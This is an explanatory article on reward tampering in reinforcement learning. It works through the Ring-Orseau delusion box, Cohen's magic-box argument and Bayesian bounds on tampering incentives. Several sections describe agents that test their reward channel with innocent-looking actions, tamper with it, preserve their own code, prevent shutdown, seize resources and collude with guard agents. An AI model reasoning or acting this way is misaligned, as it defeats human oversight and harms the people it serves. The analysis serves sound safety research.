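# Reward tampering by agents that model their own feedback: the incentive and the bounds proved on it

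## Reward, learned models of reward, and what a bound says

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, to act well over many steps. After each step the agent receives a number, the reward, and training favours behaviour that brings a larger total reward. The reward stands in for a task that somebody wants done, such as keeping a house clean. Reward tampering occurs when an agent raises the reward by changing the process that produces it, instead of doing the task.

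*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) suggests that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to run into the problem, in 2007, while designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code. Later theory mostly concerns idealised agents, and many of its results are bounds, which are limits on how much reward such an agent can expect or how much of the intended task it leaves undone.

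### States, actions and reward

The standard model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, and a transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. Those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, whatever came earlier. A reward function assigns a number to each state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and its return is the sum of the rewards that follow. Many versions shrink each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. In an example from Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86 when γ is 0.99. The expected return of a policy π from a state s is the policy's value:

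$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value. Often the agent sees only part of the state, such as a camera image rather than the whole house, so its policy has to depend on the history of what it has seen and done.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then delivers the maximum reward. To put numbers on this, suppose the robot has 100 hours to work and does not discount future reward. Cleaning gives a reward of 0.8 an hour. Standing in the shower gives 1 an hour if the casing around the sensor leaks and 0 if it doesn't. A robot that maximised its return and knew that its casing leaked would spend all 100 hours in the shower, for a return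 of 100 instead of the 80 it would get from cleaning.

### Learning to predict reward

Normally the agent does not know such things and has to learn them. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) distinguishes model-free agents, which only estimate how much return each action tends to bring, from model-based agents, which keep an explicit model of their environment and plan with it. A simple model-free robot would have to enter the shower by chance before it could learn to favour it, whereas a model-based robot can predict the reward from a shower it has never entered. In practice the distinction is not sharp, because a model-free agent may implicitly build a model while forming its estimates.

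A Bayesian agent of the model-based kind starts with a collection of candidate models and a prior, which is a probability $w_\nu$ for each model ν before any experience. Each model gives probabilities for the observations and rewards that would follow a given series of actions. The agent's own forecast for a history h is the average of these, weighted by the prior, and this average is the Bayes mixture:

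$$\xi(h) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, \nu(h)$$

As experience comes in, Bayes' rule replaces each prior weight $w_\nu$ with the posterior weight $w_\nu \nu(h) / \xi(h)$. Models that predicted the experience well gain weight and the others lose it.

Suppose the robot starts with a prior of 0.1 that its casing leaks. Under the mixture, the expected reward for a first hour in the shower is then 0.1, far below the 0.8 for cleaning. The robot then passes a dripping tap and its reward reading flickers, which happens with probability 0.5 if the casing leaks and 0.1 if it is sound. The posterior probability of a leak rises to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.09), or about 0.36, even though the robot has not touched its reward sensor.

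Even without the flicker, the robot has a reason to try the shower, because a single hour there would show whether the casing leaks. Cleaning throughout yields 80. Trying the shower first yields 100 if the casing leaks and 79.2 if it does not, since the robot then returns to cleaning with one hour lost. The average weighted by the prior is 81.28, so a robot that plans with the mixture tries the shower even though it gives a leak only one chance in ten. With fewer than 36 hours left, it would keep cleaning; after the flicker, that threshold drops to about seven. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as a general feature of Bayes-optimal policies, which balance exploration against exploitation automatically because the plan accounts for what the agent will learn.

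The extreme case is AIXI, a theoretical agent due to Marcus Hutter, whose prior covers every computable environment. No computer can run it. Smaller versions are no more practical in general, and Murphy calls the exact computation of beliefs and optimal policies for partly observed problems "wildly intractable". Everitt and Hutter defend the idealisation by arguing that any intelligent agent has an incentive to come closer to Bayesian reasoning, so agents may converge on it as they improve. They also warn against reading too much into Bayesian results for neural networks, which do not perform exact Bayesian updates. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that a real agent is smaller than the world that contains it, so its candidate models may not include the true world, and many guarantees then no longer hold. A theorem about the Bayes mixture therefore describes what ideal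 learning from a given prior leads to, and how closely a particular trained system resembles that ideal is an empirical question.

### True reward and observed reward

An ordinary MDP has one reward function, and by that function the robot in the shower is doing well. Describing what has gone wrong requires two rewards. The true reward is the score the designers intend, whether or not the agent sees it. The observed reward is the number that reaches the agent. In the 2017 paper, Everitt and colleagues write these as $\dot r$ and $\hat r$ and connect them by a corruption function, which may change a state's true reward before the agent observes it. In the shower, with a leaky casing, the true reward is 0 and the observed reward is 1. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) draws the same distinction but calls the two rewards "intended" and "implemented".

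A Bayesian agent can average over its models and pick the policy with the highest expected observed reward, as the robot does in the calculation above. Or it can maximise the expected true reward and treat the observed reward only as evidence about it. The second kind of agent has no reason to seek an observed reward it believes to be false, but it still needs some basis for deciding which observed rewards are false.

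### Tampering and gaming

Suppose that a program computes the robot's reward by applying a scoring rule to readings from a dirt sensor. The makers fitted this rule to the owner's ratings of past cleaning. The robot can interfere with the readings, the rule, or the ratings. Input tampering changes the information that the rule receives. For example, if the robot puts water on the dirt sensor, every floor registers as spotless, even though the rule still works as written. Reward-function tampering changes the rule itself, for instance by overwriting the program so that it returns 1 for every floor. Feedback tampering changes the human judgements that the makers use to learn the rule, as when the robot edits the owner's ratings or pesters the owner into praising a filthy kitchen.

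Reward gaming exploits a flaw in the rule without tampering with this machinery. If the rule gives reward for each piece of litter collected, a robot can tip the bin out onto the floor and collect the same litter again. The 2017 paper recounts a real case in which an agent trained on a boat-racing game learned to score highly by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race.

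The distinction matters because a better rule can in principle fix gaming but doesn't help if the agent can replace the rule. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, though. Everitt and colleagues observed in 2021 that input tampering is also a kind of gaming, since it leaves the rule intact and feeds it misleading inputs. They also noted that a bare MDP doesn't identify which actions tamper with the reward function. Someone has to specify which part of the environment counts as the reward function and which ways of influencing it the designers meant to allow.

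The popular terms "wireheading" and "reward hacking" do not match these categories exactly. "Wireheading" goes back to 1950s experiments in which rats pressed a button to stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, mention it as a name for any intervention by an agent in the provision of its own reward, while other writers use it only for changes to the reward function. "Reward hacking" is even looser. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) uses it for both gaming and tampering, and Africa and Ting likewise treat wireheading as one kind of reward hacking. A finding about reward hacking may therefore have nothing to do with tampering.

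### The tampering incentive

The incentive to tamper is how much the agent's best expected reward increases when tampering is among its options.

$$\Delta = V^{*}_{\text{with tampering}} - V^{*}_{\text{without}}$$

For an agent that maximises observed reward, both values are measured in observed reward. The difference between them cannot be negative, because an agent that has the option can always decline it. For the robot, the difference is 100 − 80 = 20 with a leaky casing and 0 with a sound one. Under the robot's own mixture, before it has learned anything, the difference is 81.28 − 80 = 1.28. The first two figures use the probabilities in the world and the third uses the robot's beliefs, so anyone who says an agent "has an incentive" needs to specify which they are using.

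Demski and Garrabrant give an informal argument for expecting a positive incentive. They imagine programmers who press a button whenever AIXI does something they like. Taking control of the button earns more reward than working out what the programmers want, so a capable reward maximiser that understands the situation will try to take control of it. Africa and Ting prove a version of this as a lemma. They assume rewards between 0 and 1, a tampering action that is available in every state and always yields an observed reward of 1, and task actions that yield at most some $r_{\text{task}}$ below 1 on average. Then tampering now beats doing the task now and behaving optimally afterwards by at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$, the reward lost by delaying tampering one step. If the agent can never tamper, it loses at least that much on every step, so the full incentive is at least $(1 - r_{\text{task}})/(1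 - \gamma)$. With $r_{\text{task}}$ at 0.8 and γ at 0.9, the two bounds are 0.2 and 2. The proof is short because the lemma assumes that tampering sacrifices no reward, always works and is always available. It is harder to say how much of the incentive remains when an agent must first find out whether tampering works.

An agent with an incentive to tamper may still not do so, because it lacks the skill or because its training never leads it to the opportunity. An agent can also fail badly when the incentive is tiny. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) reports such a case in small agents with simulated needs that grew over time. The agents received reward for relieving these needs, and one extra action reset them all at once. On a grid small enough for exact calculation, the reset action added only 0.012 or 0.048 to the best achievable return, depending on how fast the needs grew. The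 optimal policy used it once or twice and then finished the task, but trained agents did not behave this way. In a larger puzzle, where the agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, they succeeded in 71 of 80 training runs without the reset action but in only 2 of 80 with it, where their choices stayed close to random. Since the incentive was so small, the fault lay with the learning process rather than with what the reward favoured.

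### How to read a bound

A bound is a proved inequality. If the theorem's assumptions hold, an upper bound means a quantity cannot exceed a stated level, and a lower bound means it cannot fall below one. For an agent that might tamper, the meaning of a bound depends on which reward it limits, whether it is an upper or lower bound, and whether it holds in every environment or only on average.

Confusing observed reward with true reward is the most serious mistake. Suppose somebody proves that the robot with a leaky casing will collect an observed reward of at least 95. Cleaning earns a reward of at most 80, so this bound implies that the robot will tamper, even though it looks like a guarantee of good performance. A lower bound on true reward would be reassuring, whereas an upper bound would be bad news because it limits how well the robot can perform. For the gain from tampering, an upper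 bound is reassuring because it limits the incentive to tamper, and a positive lower bound shows that the incentive exists.

Many results use regret, the true reward an agent misses compared with the best policy that knows the real environment. Take the robot that tries the shower in its first hour and stays there if it pays:

- Leaky casing: the best policy earns 80 in true reward and the robot earns 0, so its regret is 80.
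- Sound casing: the best policy earns 80 and the robot earns 79.2, so its regret is 0.8.

The robot with the leaky casing has zero regret when regret is measured in observed reward, because no policy could have given it more observed reward.

The same two figures give different bounds for one robot following one policy, depending on the kind of guarantee. A worst-case bound must hold in every environment of a class, so here it could not be lower than 80. A prior-averaged bound weights each environment by its prior probability, so it could be as low as 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 8.72. *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Bandit Structure in Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Gottesman and Doshi-Velez, 2022) points out that a worst-case bound is automatically a prior-averaged one as well. The converse is false, because a robot can have an average regret below 9 and still do no cleaning in one case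 out of ten. Prior-averaged bounds also generally assume that the algorithm knows the distribution from which the environment comes, so a poor prior can make them worthless.

Zhang and colleagues also quote a typical bound from ordinary reinforcement learning. It concerns posterior sampling, in which the agent draws one model from its posterior at the start of each episode and follows the best policy for that model. With S states, A actions, episodes of H steps and T steps in all, the prior-averaged regret is at most a constant times

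$$H S \sqrt{A T \log(SAT)}$$

This grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero as T grows. The theorem gives an upper bound on regret, averaged over the prior and measured in the reward that the agent receives. In an MDP without corruption, the received reward is also the true reward. If the prior includes robots with leaky casings, the theorem applies to them too, and a small regret for such a robot means that it has learned to spend almost all its time in the shower.

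## An agent unsure what its reward measures: bounds on what testing and tampering pay

Africa and Ting's lemma does not cover an agent that is unsure whether tampering works. One early treatment of the problem also omits that uncertainty and describes what different kinds of agent would do once they were fairly sure they could control their own inputs.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, divide the world into an inner environment, where the task is, and a delusion box through which all of the agent's observations pass. At each step the agent sends an ordinary action to the inner environment and a small program $d_t$ to the box. The box runs this program on the environment's output $o^e_t$, and the agent receives the result:

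$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

At first the program returns its input unchanged. If the agent swaps it for one that overwrites every reward with 1, the agent receives the maximum reward from then on, whatever happens in the inner environment.

Ring and Orseau compare four idealised agents that have the same structure as AIXI but maximise different things:

- The reinforcement learning agent maximises the reward contained in its observations.
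- The goal-seeking agent scores once, when its observations satisfy a stated goal, and the score halves with every step of delay.
- The prediction-seeking agent scores whenever it correctly predicts its next observation.
- The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many candidate environments as it can.

Suppose the reinforcement learning agent gives probability P to the existence of a delusion box, and expects a reward of $\bar r$ a step if there is a box and it leaves the box alone. Programming the box to deliver 1 is worth at least P a step. Leaving the box alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if every world without a box would pay the maximum reward. The agent therefore uses the box no later than when

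$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

For an $\bar r$ of 0.8, this threshold is about 0.83. The assumptions in the calculation are deliberately unfavorable to the box, so the agent may well start sooner.

The goal-seeking agent can need much less confidence, because it may be able to forge evidence of success faster than it can succeed. If the honest route takes ten steps and three forged observations would satisfy the goal, it uses the box once P exceeds $2^{-7}$, which is less than 1 per cent. The prediction-seeking agent programs the box to produce a sequence it can predict perfectly, since real observations would only cause errors. Both agents stop receiving real observations, but the reinforcement learning agent still receives them because it can overwrite the reward and leave everything else unchanged.

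Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box. It learns nothing about the inner environment from a box that shows it what it has just programmed, so it could never tell apart the many candidate worlds that contain a box. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. But it avoids the box only because it has no task beyond learning, and it would have no reason to keep cleaning a kitchen once it had nothing left to learn there.

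In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard instead proposes defining the agent's utility on its learned model of the environment rather than on its raw observations. If the model is accurate, the agent then gains nothing by forging observations. Hibbard answers worries about accuracy by arguing that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. The remedy also requires designers who can specify which states of the modelled world are good. If they cannot, the agent has to infer this from feedback, which arrives through a channel it may be able to control.

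Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" backed by "arguments" and don't claim to have proved theorems. They also assume that the agent has already explored enough to make P as high as each argument requires. Their agents are therefore already convinced, and a separate argument is needed to show how an agent would become convinced.

### The magic box and the camera

Cohen and colleagues make such an argument with a thought experiment that makes the designers' job as easy as possible. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always accurately measures how good the world is. The designers point a camera at the display, a program reads the digits from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent starts without a model of the world and has to learn how its actions affect its reward.

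In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview for Hear This Idea, Cohen describes two models that such an agent could form. In the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box. In the proximal model, it equals the number the camera captures. Other models belong to the same family, such as one in which the reward equals the number sent down the wire from the camera.

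As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, the two numbers are the same, so both models assign the same probability to the agent's whole history h. Bayes' rule then leaves their relative weight where it began:

$$\frac{w(\text{proximal} \mid h)}{w(\text{distal} \mid h)} = \frac{w(\text{proximal})}{w(\text{distal})} \times \frac{\text{proximal}(h)}{\text{distal}(h)} = \frac{w(\text{proximal})}{w(\text{distal})}$$

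An agent that initially assigns a 10% probability to the proximal model still assigns it 10% after a million steps of honest work. More data of the same kind cannot change that probability, however carefully the designers collect it.

An experiment can test the distal model. In an article for The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter give the example of an agent that puts a sheet of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, because it reaches the agent through the camera, and this shows that the distal model is false as an account of the agent's past rewards. Cohen and colleagues make the general point that a large reward is supposed to be a message that something in the world is satisfactory, but the agent may conclude that the sending of the message was itself the satisfactory thing, and no observation can refute this.

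### Two bounds on what the agent can expect

Whether the agent has reason to run the experiment depends on how much reward it expects if it does and if it doesn't. Two standard facts about Bayesian agents, both older than the work of Cohen and colleagues, bound that expectation. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002) proves the main inequalities for general environments, and *Complexity of stochastic branch and bound methods for belief tree search* (Dimitrakakis, 2009) gives a version for MDPs with a three-sentence proof.

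Take any fixed policy π. Its expected return under the Bayes mixture is the sum, over all possible histories, of each history's return times its probability. The mixture's probabilities are prior-weighted averages of the models' probabilities, so the expected return is a prior-weighted average as well:

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi} = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

A Bayes-optimal agent follows the policy with the highest value under the mixture, so it expects at least as much as π would bring. That gives the lower bound. For the upper bound, consider how the Bayes-optimal policy performs in each model separately. In model ν it cannot earn more than $V^{*}_{\nu}$, the return of the best policy for that model, and averaging over the models preserves the inequality. Together:

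$$\sum_{\nu} w_\nu V^{\pi}_{\nu} \;\le\; V^{*}_{\xi} \;\le\; \sum_{\nu} w_\nu V^{*}_{\nu}$$

The upper bound is the value the agent would expect if it knew it would learn which model is true before its first action. Any fixed policy gives a lower bound, and a better policy gives a higher one. A policy is fixed if it doesn't depend on facts the agent hasn't observed, so a policy of running an experiment and acting on the result is fixed.

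Researchers normally use these bounds because the exact value is hard to compute. *Monte-Carlo utility estimates for Bayesian reinforcement learning* (2013) describes how to estimate the bounds from sampled models and act on the estimates. Relying on the upper bound makes the agent exploratory, and relying on the lower bound makes it conservative. For an agent that might tamper, the bounds also constrain how strong its incentive to tamper can be.

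### An example with 1,001 steps

Suppose the agent has 1,001 steps and does not discount future reward. Honest work yields a reward of 0.8 per step under both models. Tampering yields 1 per step if the proximal model holds and 0 if the distal model holds. The agent can also use one step for a test that yields no reward but reveals which model holds. It assigns the proximal model a prior probability of 0.1.

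| Policy | Return if the proximal model holds | Return if the distal model holds | Prior-weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work throughout | 800.8 | 800.8 | 800.8 |
| Tamper throughout | 1,001 | 0 | 100.1 |
| Test, then commit to what pays | 1,000 | 800 | 820 |
| Best policy for each model, known in advance | 1,001 | 800.8 | 820.82 |

An agent that cannot test or tamper has an expected reward of 800.8. With those options, its expected reward is between 820 and 820.82, where the lower bound comes from testing and then committing. The tampering incentive is therefore between 19.2 and 20.02. If the agent can also try tampering for a single step and stop, as the robot did in the shower, the trial also serves as a test and gives a reward of 1 when the proximal model holds. The expected reward rises to 820.1, the exact optimum for these options, so the incentive is 19.3.

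The lower bound shows an incentive to tamper only when it is computed with a policy that learns something and changes its actions accordingly. Dimitrakakis uses the policy that would be best in a single averaged MDP. In that MDP, tampering gives a reward of 0.1 a step and work gives 0.8, so the policy is to work throughout, and the resulting lower bound of 800.8 shows no incentive to tamper.

Testing is worthwhile for priors far below 0.1. For a prior of p on the proximal model, testing and then committing beats working throughout when

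$$1000p + 800(1-p) > 800.8$$

which simplifies to p > 0.004. Without a test, the agent would have to commit to tampering blind, and this pays only if p exceeds 0.8. The option of a one-step test thus lowers the confidence the agent needs by a factor of 200.

The same calculation works for other numbers. Let c be the reward that the agent gives up by testing, g the extra reward per step from successful tampering, and N the number of steps left after the test. Testing pays when

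$$p \, g \, N > c$$

In the example, g is 0.2, N is 1,000 and c is 0.8. If the reward lost by testing stays the same, a horizon ten times as long lowers the threshold for p to about a tenth, so an agent that plans far enough ahead will test even a very unlikely model.

### What happens to the true reward

These figures all measure observed reward. If honest work is worth 0.8 per step to the designers, and testing and tampering are worth nothing, then the expected true reward under the agent's prior is 0.9 × 800 = 720 for testing and then committing, compared with 800.8 for working throughout. The agent tests anyway because its calculation doesn't include true reward.

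Even 720 is too optimistic. The 0.9 probability that the agent gives the distal model reflects its ignorance, and there is no real chance that the sheet of paper will leave the reward unchanged. The agent judges the test by the signal it receives, which comes through the camera. It therefore finds that the proximal model holds, collects an observed reward of 1,000 and delivers a true reward of 0.

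One might hope that a Bayes-optimal agent would find some better plan that happens to leave more of the work done. A lemma in Hutter's paper limits this hope. Take any reference policy and write $L_\nu$ for the observed reward it misses in model ν, compared with the best policy for that model. The Bayes-optimal policy has the smallest prior-weighted average loss of any policy, so its average is at most $\sum_\nu w_\nu L_\nu$. Its loss in one particular model, multiplied by that model's prior weight, cannot exceed the whole average. Hence

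$$\text{loss of the Bayes-optimal policy in } \nu \;\le\; \frac{1}{w_\nu}\sum_{\nu'} w_{\nu'} L_{\nu'}$$

If the reference policy is to test and then commit, it loses 1 under the proximal model and 0.8 under the distal model, for a weighted average of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. The Bayes-optimal agent's average loss can be no higher, so it misses at most 0.82 / 0.1 = 8.2 of observed reward when the proximal model holds. In that case, each step of honest work earns it 0.2 less than tampering would. It therefore works honestly for at most 41 steps on average, and delivers at most 32.8 of a possible 800.8 in true reward.

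The limit of 8.2 stays the same if the agent has a million steps instead of 1,001. Hutter proves a similar general result. If some policy's average reward per step approaches the best possible in every environment of a class, the Bayes-optimal policy's average does too. As with the regret bound for posterior sampling, an agent that can control its reward channel meets this guarantee by spending a shrinking share of its time on honest work.

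### The assumptions behind the test

The arithmetic applies to an agent that has thought of both models, plans rationally, considers the proximal model likely enough and can run a test that gives up little reward. Cohen and colleagues state these conditions as four assumptions about advanced agents, and add two more about whether such an agent could take control of its reward. In a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen defends all six and assigns them probabilities that deliberately favour the other side. These are one researcher's judgements, but they show where Cohen thinks the argument is most likely to fail.

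An advanced agent must be at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about an unknown environment. Cohen's example is an agent that talks to a depressed patient. It could hardly outperform a human therapist without hypotheses about what causes the depression and what might relieve it. In another example, an agent plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each, and can do well only if it spends the first few rounds working out what earns points. Some critics object that a successful agent need not think about reward at all, and whether trained systems do is an empirical matter. Cohen concedes the point for narrow tasks such as chess but argues that an agent that has to learn new goals must treat some observation as evidence of success, and may be able to interfere with that observation. The argument is convincing for such agents but is much weaker for a system that has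 stopped learning and no longer receives rewards, since that system could not learn anything from testing what its reward measures. Cohen expects few developers to give up continual learning without a good reason.

The essay also assumes that the agent weighs the benefits and drawbacks of gathering information and acts accordingly. Such an agent need not test everything. If one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than another and only the next five rewards matter, a rational agent ignores the unlikely one. Cohen regards the assumption as a natural result of progress in reinforcement learning but not an inevitable one, since Cohen's own pessimistic agent violates it, as does quantilisation. The essay allows a 40 per cent chance that the assumption fails for at least 40 per cent of the relevant advanced agents, its largest concession on any single assumption. Trained agents can also,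 by accident, plan far less rationally than this assumes, as Metoyer's agents did with their reset action, but an agent with that defect may also be bad at its task.

The assumption about prior weight, one of the six, is that the agent does not start with a large bias against the proximal model. Cohen gives an exception, which is an agent that has only ever played chess. A world that consists of a chessboard, with reward for winning, takes very little to describe. The proximal model has to include the Earth, a computer that simulates the game, and a memory cell that records the result. Cohen expects a chess agent to dismiss the proximal model without testing it, and adds that it is hard to see how moving pawns could test it.

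AIXI's prior halves a program's weight with each extra bit of length, so we can calculate how large a bias toward the distal model would stop the agent from testing the proximal one. In the example with 1,001 steps, a proximal model eight bits longer than the distal one would have a prior of 1/257, just under the threshold of 0.004, and the agent would not test it. With a billion steps after the test, 28 bits would be enough. The extra detail in the chess case surely takes far more than 28 bits, so the exception holds for an agent with this kind of prior.

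An agent that does useful work in the physical world already needs a detailed model of cameras, computers and people, so the proximal model may add hardly any extra bits. Cohen considers whether developers might keep advanced agents in small artificial worlds and extract useful answers from them, as they did with AlphaTensor, a system that searches for faster ways to multiply matrices. Cohen answers that a human had to spot that this small problem was worth solving, and that an agent advanced enough to be dangerous would be better at spotting such problems itself, so its operators would have little reason to confine it to one. Cohen also argues that an agent which rules out hypotheses a human would find reasonable is dogmatic, and that dogmatism tends to damage competence in general. A broad habit of dismissing hypotheses may do that, but a narrow bias against one family of models about reward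 need not.

Designers might therefore try to create the bias deliberately. One of Cohen's interviewers suggested holding sheets of paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that these rewards do not count. Cohen imagines the designers pressing a button to signal this. The distal model stays the same, but the proximal model has to become slightly longer, something like "the reward is what the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button". It still fits the data, because the agent receives no genuine reward while the button is down that could contradict its predictions. Cohen suggests that many such complications might make the proximal model so complex that the agent never considers it, and leaves it to others to find out whether this is a reasonable approach.

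By the arithmetic above, the approach needs few bits, since each doubling of the horizon adds only one. But a model in which the reward is whatever number enters a certain memory cell may not need a special clause for the button, since the button is one of the things that affect what enters the cell. The designers would have to make every model in the proximal family more complex, including those they had not thought of. They would also need to know that the trained system's biases resemble a prior based on program length, which Cohen's argument does not establish.

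The remaining condition is that the agent can run a test without giving up much reward. Cohen's argument for this is that the agent can search a large set of actions. Anyone who claims that every test must lose a lot of reward has to show that none of those actions would do the job at a smaller loss, which is hard to show for an agent cleverer than they are. A smaller loss also lowers the prior the agent needs before it will test. If the test in the example lost 0.001 in reward instead of 0.8, the agent would run it for any prior above 0.000005. A shorter horizon raises that threshold. With a prior of 0.1 and the original loss of 0.8, testing increases expected reward only if at least 41 steps follow, which is why short episodes are among the proposed remedies.

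People who notice the agent interfering with its camera may switch it off, and Cohen expects they would. Suppose the test in the example has a probability q of ending all future reward. The agent then expects (1 − q) × 820 from testing, which exceeds 800.8 only if q is below about 2.3 per cent. A longer horizon barely raises this limit, and never above 2.5 per cent, because the agent has more to lose as well as more to gain. So an agent under competent supervision has reason to leave the camera alone unless it can find a test that looks innocent. Cohen thinks a sufficiently advanced agent usually could. This is plausible, but it depends on how closely people watch the agent as well as on how clever the agent is.

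### From testing to securing the channel

Once the test has refuted the distal model, the agent maximises the number that the camera records over its whole horizon. Holding up a sheet of paper marked "1" achieves this for the moment. The reward per step then cannot go any higher, so the agent can gain more only by making interruptions less likely. Cohen gives the example of raising the probability of maximal reward over the next million years from $1-10^{-6}$ to $1-10^{-7}$. A human would not bother with such a small improvement, but an agent with no other use for its resources would choose it. Cohen and Hutter conclude that the agent would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth to protect its camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and human interference.

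Ring and Orseau reach a similar conclusion for an agent whose environment can rewrite its program. In their simplified case, the only alternative program is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the delusion box to output 0. The original agent can use the box to receive a reward of 1 at every step until something replaces its program. The optimal reinforcement learning agent therefore behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code.

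Cohen's interviewers ask why the agent wouldn't just rewrite the part of its memory that stores the reward. Cohen answers that under every model that fits the agent's past, this would bring high reward only until someone noticed and shut the agent down. An agent with a long horizon would therefore also have to prevent the shutdown. The interviewers also suggest that the argument depends mainly on the possibility of human interference, whichever model the agent believes. Cohen partly agrees. An agent convinced of the distal model might seek power too, but it would use that power to raise the number on the magic box, which by assumption reports how good the world is, so the test determines what the agent would use power for.

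The last two assumptions concern whether the agent can succeed. The first is that if nobody can conceive of a theoretical argument that rules out an achievement, it is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough set of actions. This puts the burden of proof on those who doubt the achievement is possible, which is weaker support than evidence that a workable plan exists. Cohen accepts that taking over the world looks hard and that large groups of people have tried and failed. It also seems possible to make the assumption fail by design, for example by sealing the agent and its operator in a room during each short episode and restricting the agent's output to text. The second assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable opponent at any game it is possible to win. Cohen acknowledges that this amounts to saying that the idea of a dangerously advanced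 agent makes sense, so a critic would do better to dispute whether anyone will build one.

Using other artificial agents as guards does not obviously help. If the guards are reward maximisers that would take over their own reward channels given the chance, the strongest agent can offer to secure maximal reward for all of them, and Cohen sees no reason for them to refuse. Two equally matched agents with directly opposed goals might hold each other back for a time, but Cohen thinks any small advantage, such as winning more of the operators' trust, would upset the balance. Cohen gives no more than a 10 per cent chance that every dangerously advanced agent built without special precautions will break at least one of the six assumptions.

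The incentive to tamper also depends on whether the agent can secure the channel. In the example, tampering yields a reward of 1 at every step once the proximal model has passed its test, but only if nobody intervenes. If people would notice the tampering and shut the agent down within three steps, tampering would yield at most 3, and the agent would do better to work for the remaining 1,000 steps. Cohen says much the same about agents that are advanced but unable to take over, arguing that tampering is a poor way for them to maximise long-term reward because anything that looks bad gets them shut off. Such an agent would do honest work under either model of its reward, so its designers could not tell from its good record which model it believed.

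## Agents that learn their reward function while acting on it

The agents in Cohen's argument try to maximise the reward signal they receive. Designers could instead build an agent that treats this signal as evidence about which reward function it should maximise. Such an agent can still have an incentive to tamper, even though it seems to have no use for a false signal, because it scores its own behaviour by whatever reward function it ends up believing in. If its actions affect the evidence, it can score higher by steering its beliefs towards a reward function that is easy to satisfy.

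### Reward as evidence

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) analyzes this problem using a chess-playing agent that takes a single action. The action leads to a state s, which includes the board position and the condition of the agent's reward sensor. A judge awards a true reward u\*(s), but the agent does not know the function u\*. The sensor then delivers an observed reward r, which may differ from u\*(s).

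The agent has two sets of beliefs. B predicts what it will experience: B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability of observing reward r there. C concerns what is valuable, and starts as a prior C(u) over candidates for u\*. When the agent observes r in state s, it takes the reading at face value and discards every candidate that does not assign r to s:

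$$C(u \mid s, r) = \frac{C(u)\,[u(s) = r]}{\sum_{u'} C(u')\,[u'(s) = r]}$$

The square bracket equals 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The agent values an action by how good it expects to consider the outcome after this update:

$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_r B(r \mid s) \sum_u u(s)\,C(u \mid s, r)$$

Every candidate that survives the update assigns exactly r to the state, so the sum over u equals r. V(a) is therefore the expected observed reward, although the formula seems meant to measure true reward. The agent behaves like an ordinary reinforcement learner and has the same incentive to tamper.

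In a numerical example, the agent can either reach a neutral position or lose, and it can set its sensor to report anything. A loss is worth −1 under the first candidate function and 1 under the second, while the neutral position is worth 0 under both. The agent correctly considers the first candidate more likely and assigns it a prior of 2/3. If the agent loses and sets the sensor to 1, the reading rules out the first candidate, and the agent concludes that it has achieved a value of 1. It therefore chooses to lose, since the neutral position is worth only 0.

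Everitt and Hutter's remedy uses the fact that C also predicts rewards. The probability it gives to r in state s is the total prior weight of the candidates that assign r to s. The agent may take an action only if both sets of beliefs make the same prediction in every state that could follow:

$$B(s \mid a) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s) \text{ for every } r$$

In a lost position with a working sensor, B and C both predict a reading of −1 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3. If the agent has fixed the sensor at 1, B predicts a reading of 1 with certainty while C still assigns it probability 1/3, so the condition forbids fixing the sensor. Losing with a working sensor has an expected value of −1/3, so the agent chooses the neutral position.

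The general proof takes one line. For a permitted action, replace B(r | s) with C(r | s) in the agent's expected belief about u. Since C(r | s) is also the denominator of the update, it cancels:

$$\sum_r C(r \mid s)\,C(u \mid s, r) = C(u) \sum_r [u(s) = r] = C(u)$$

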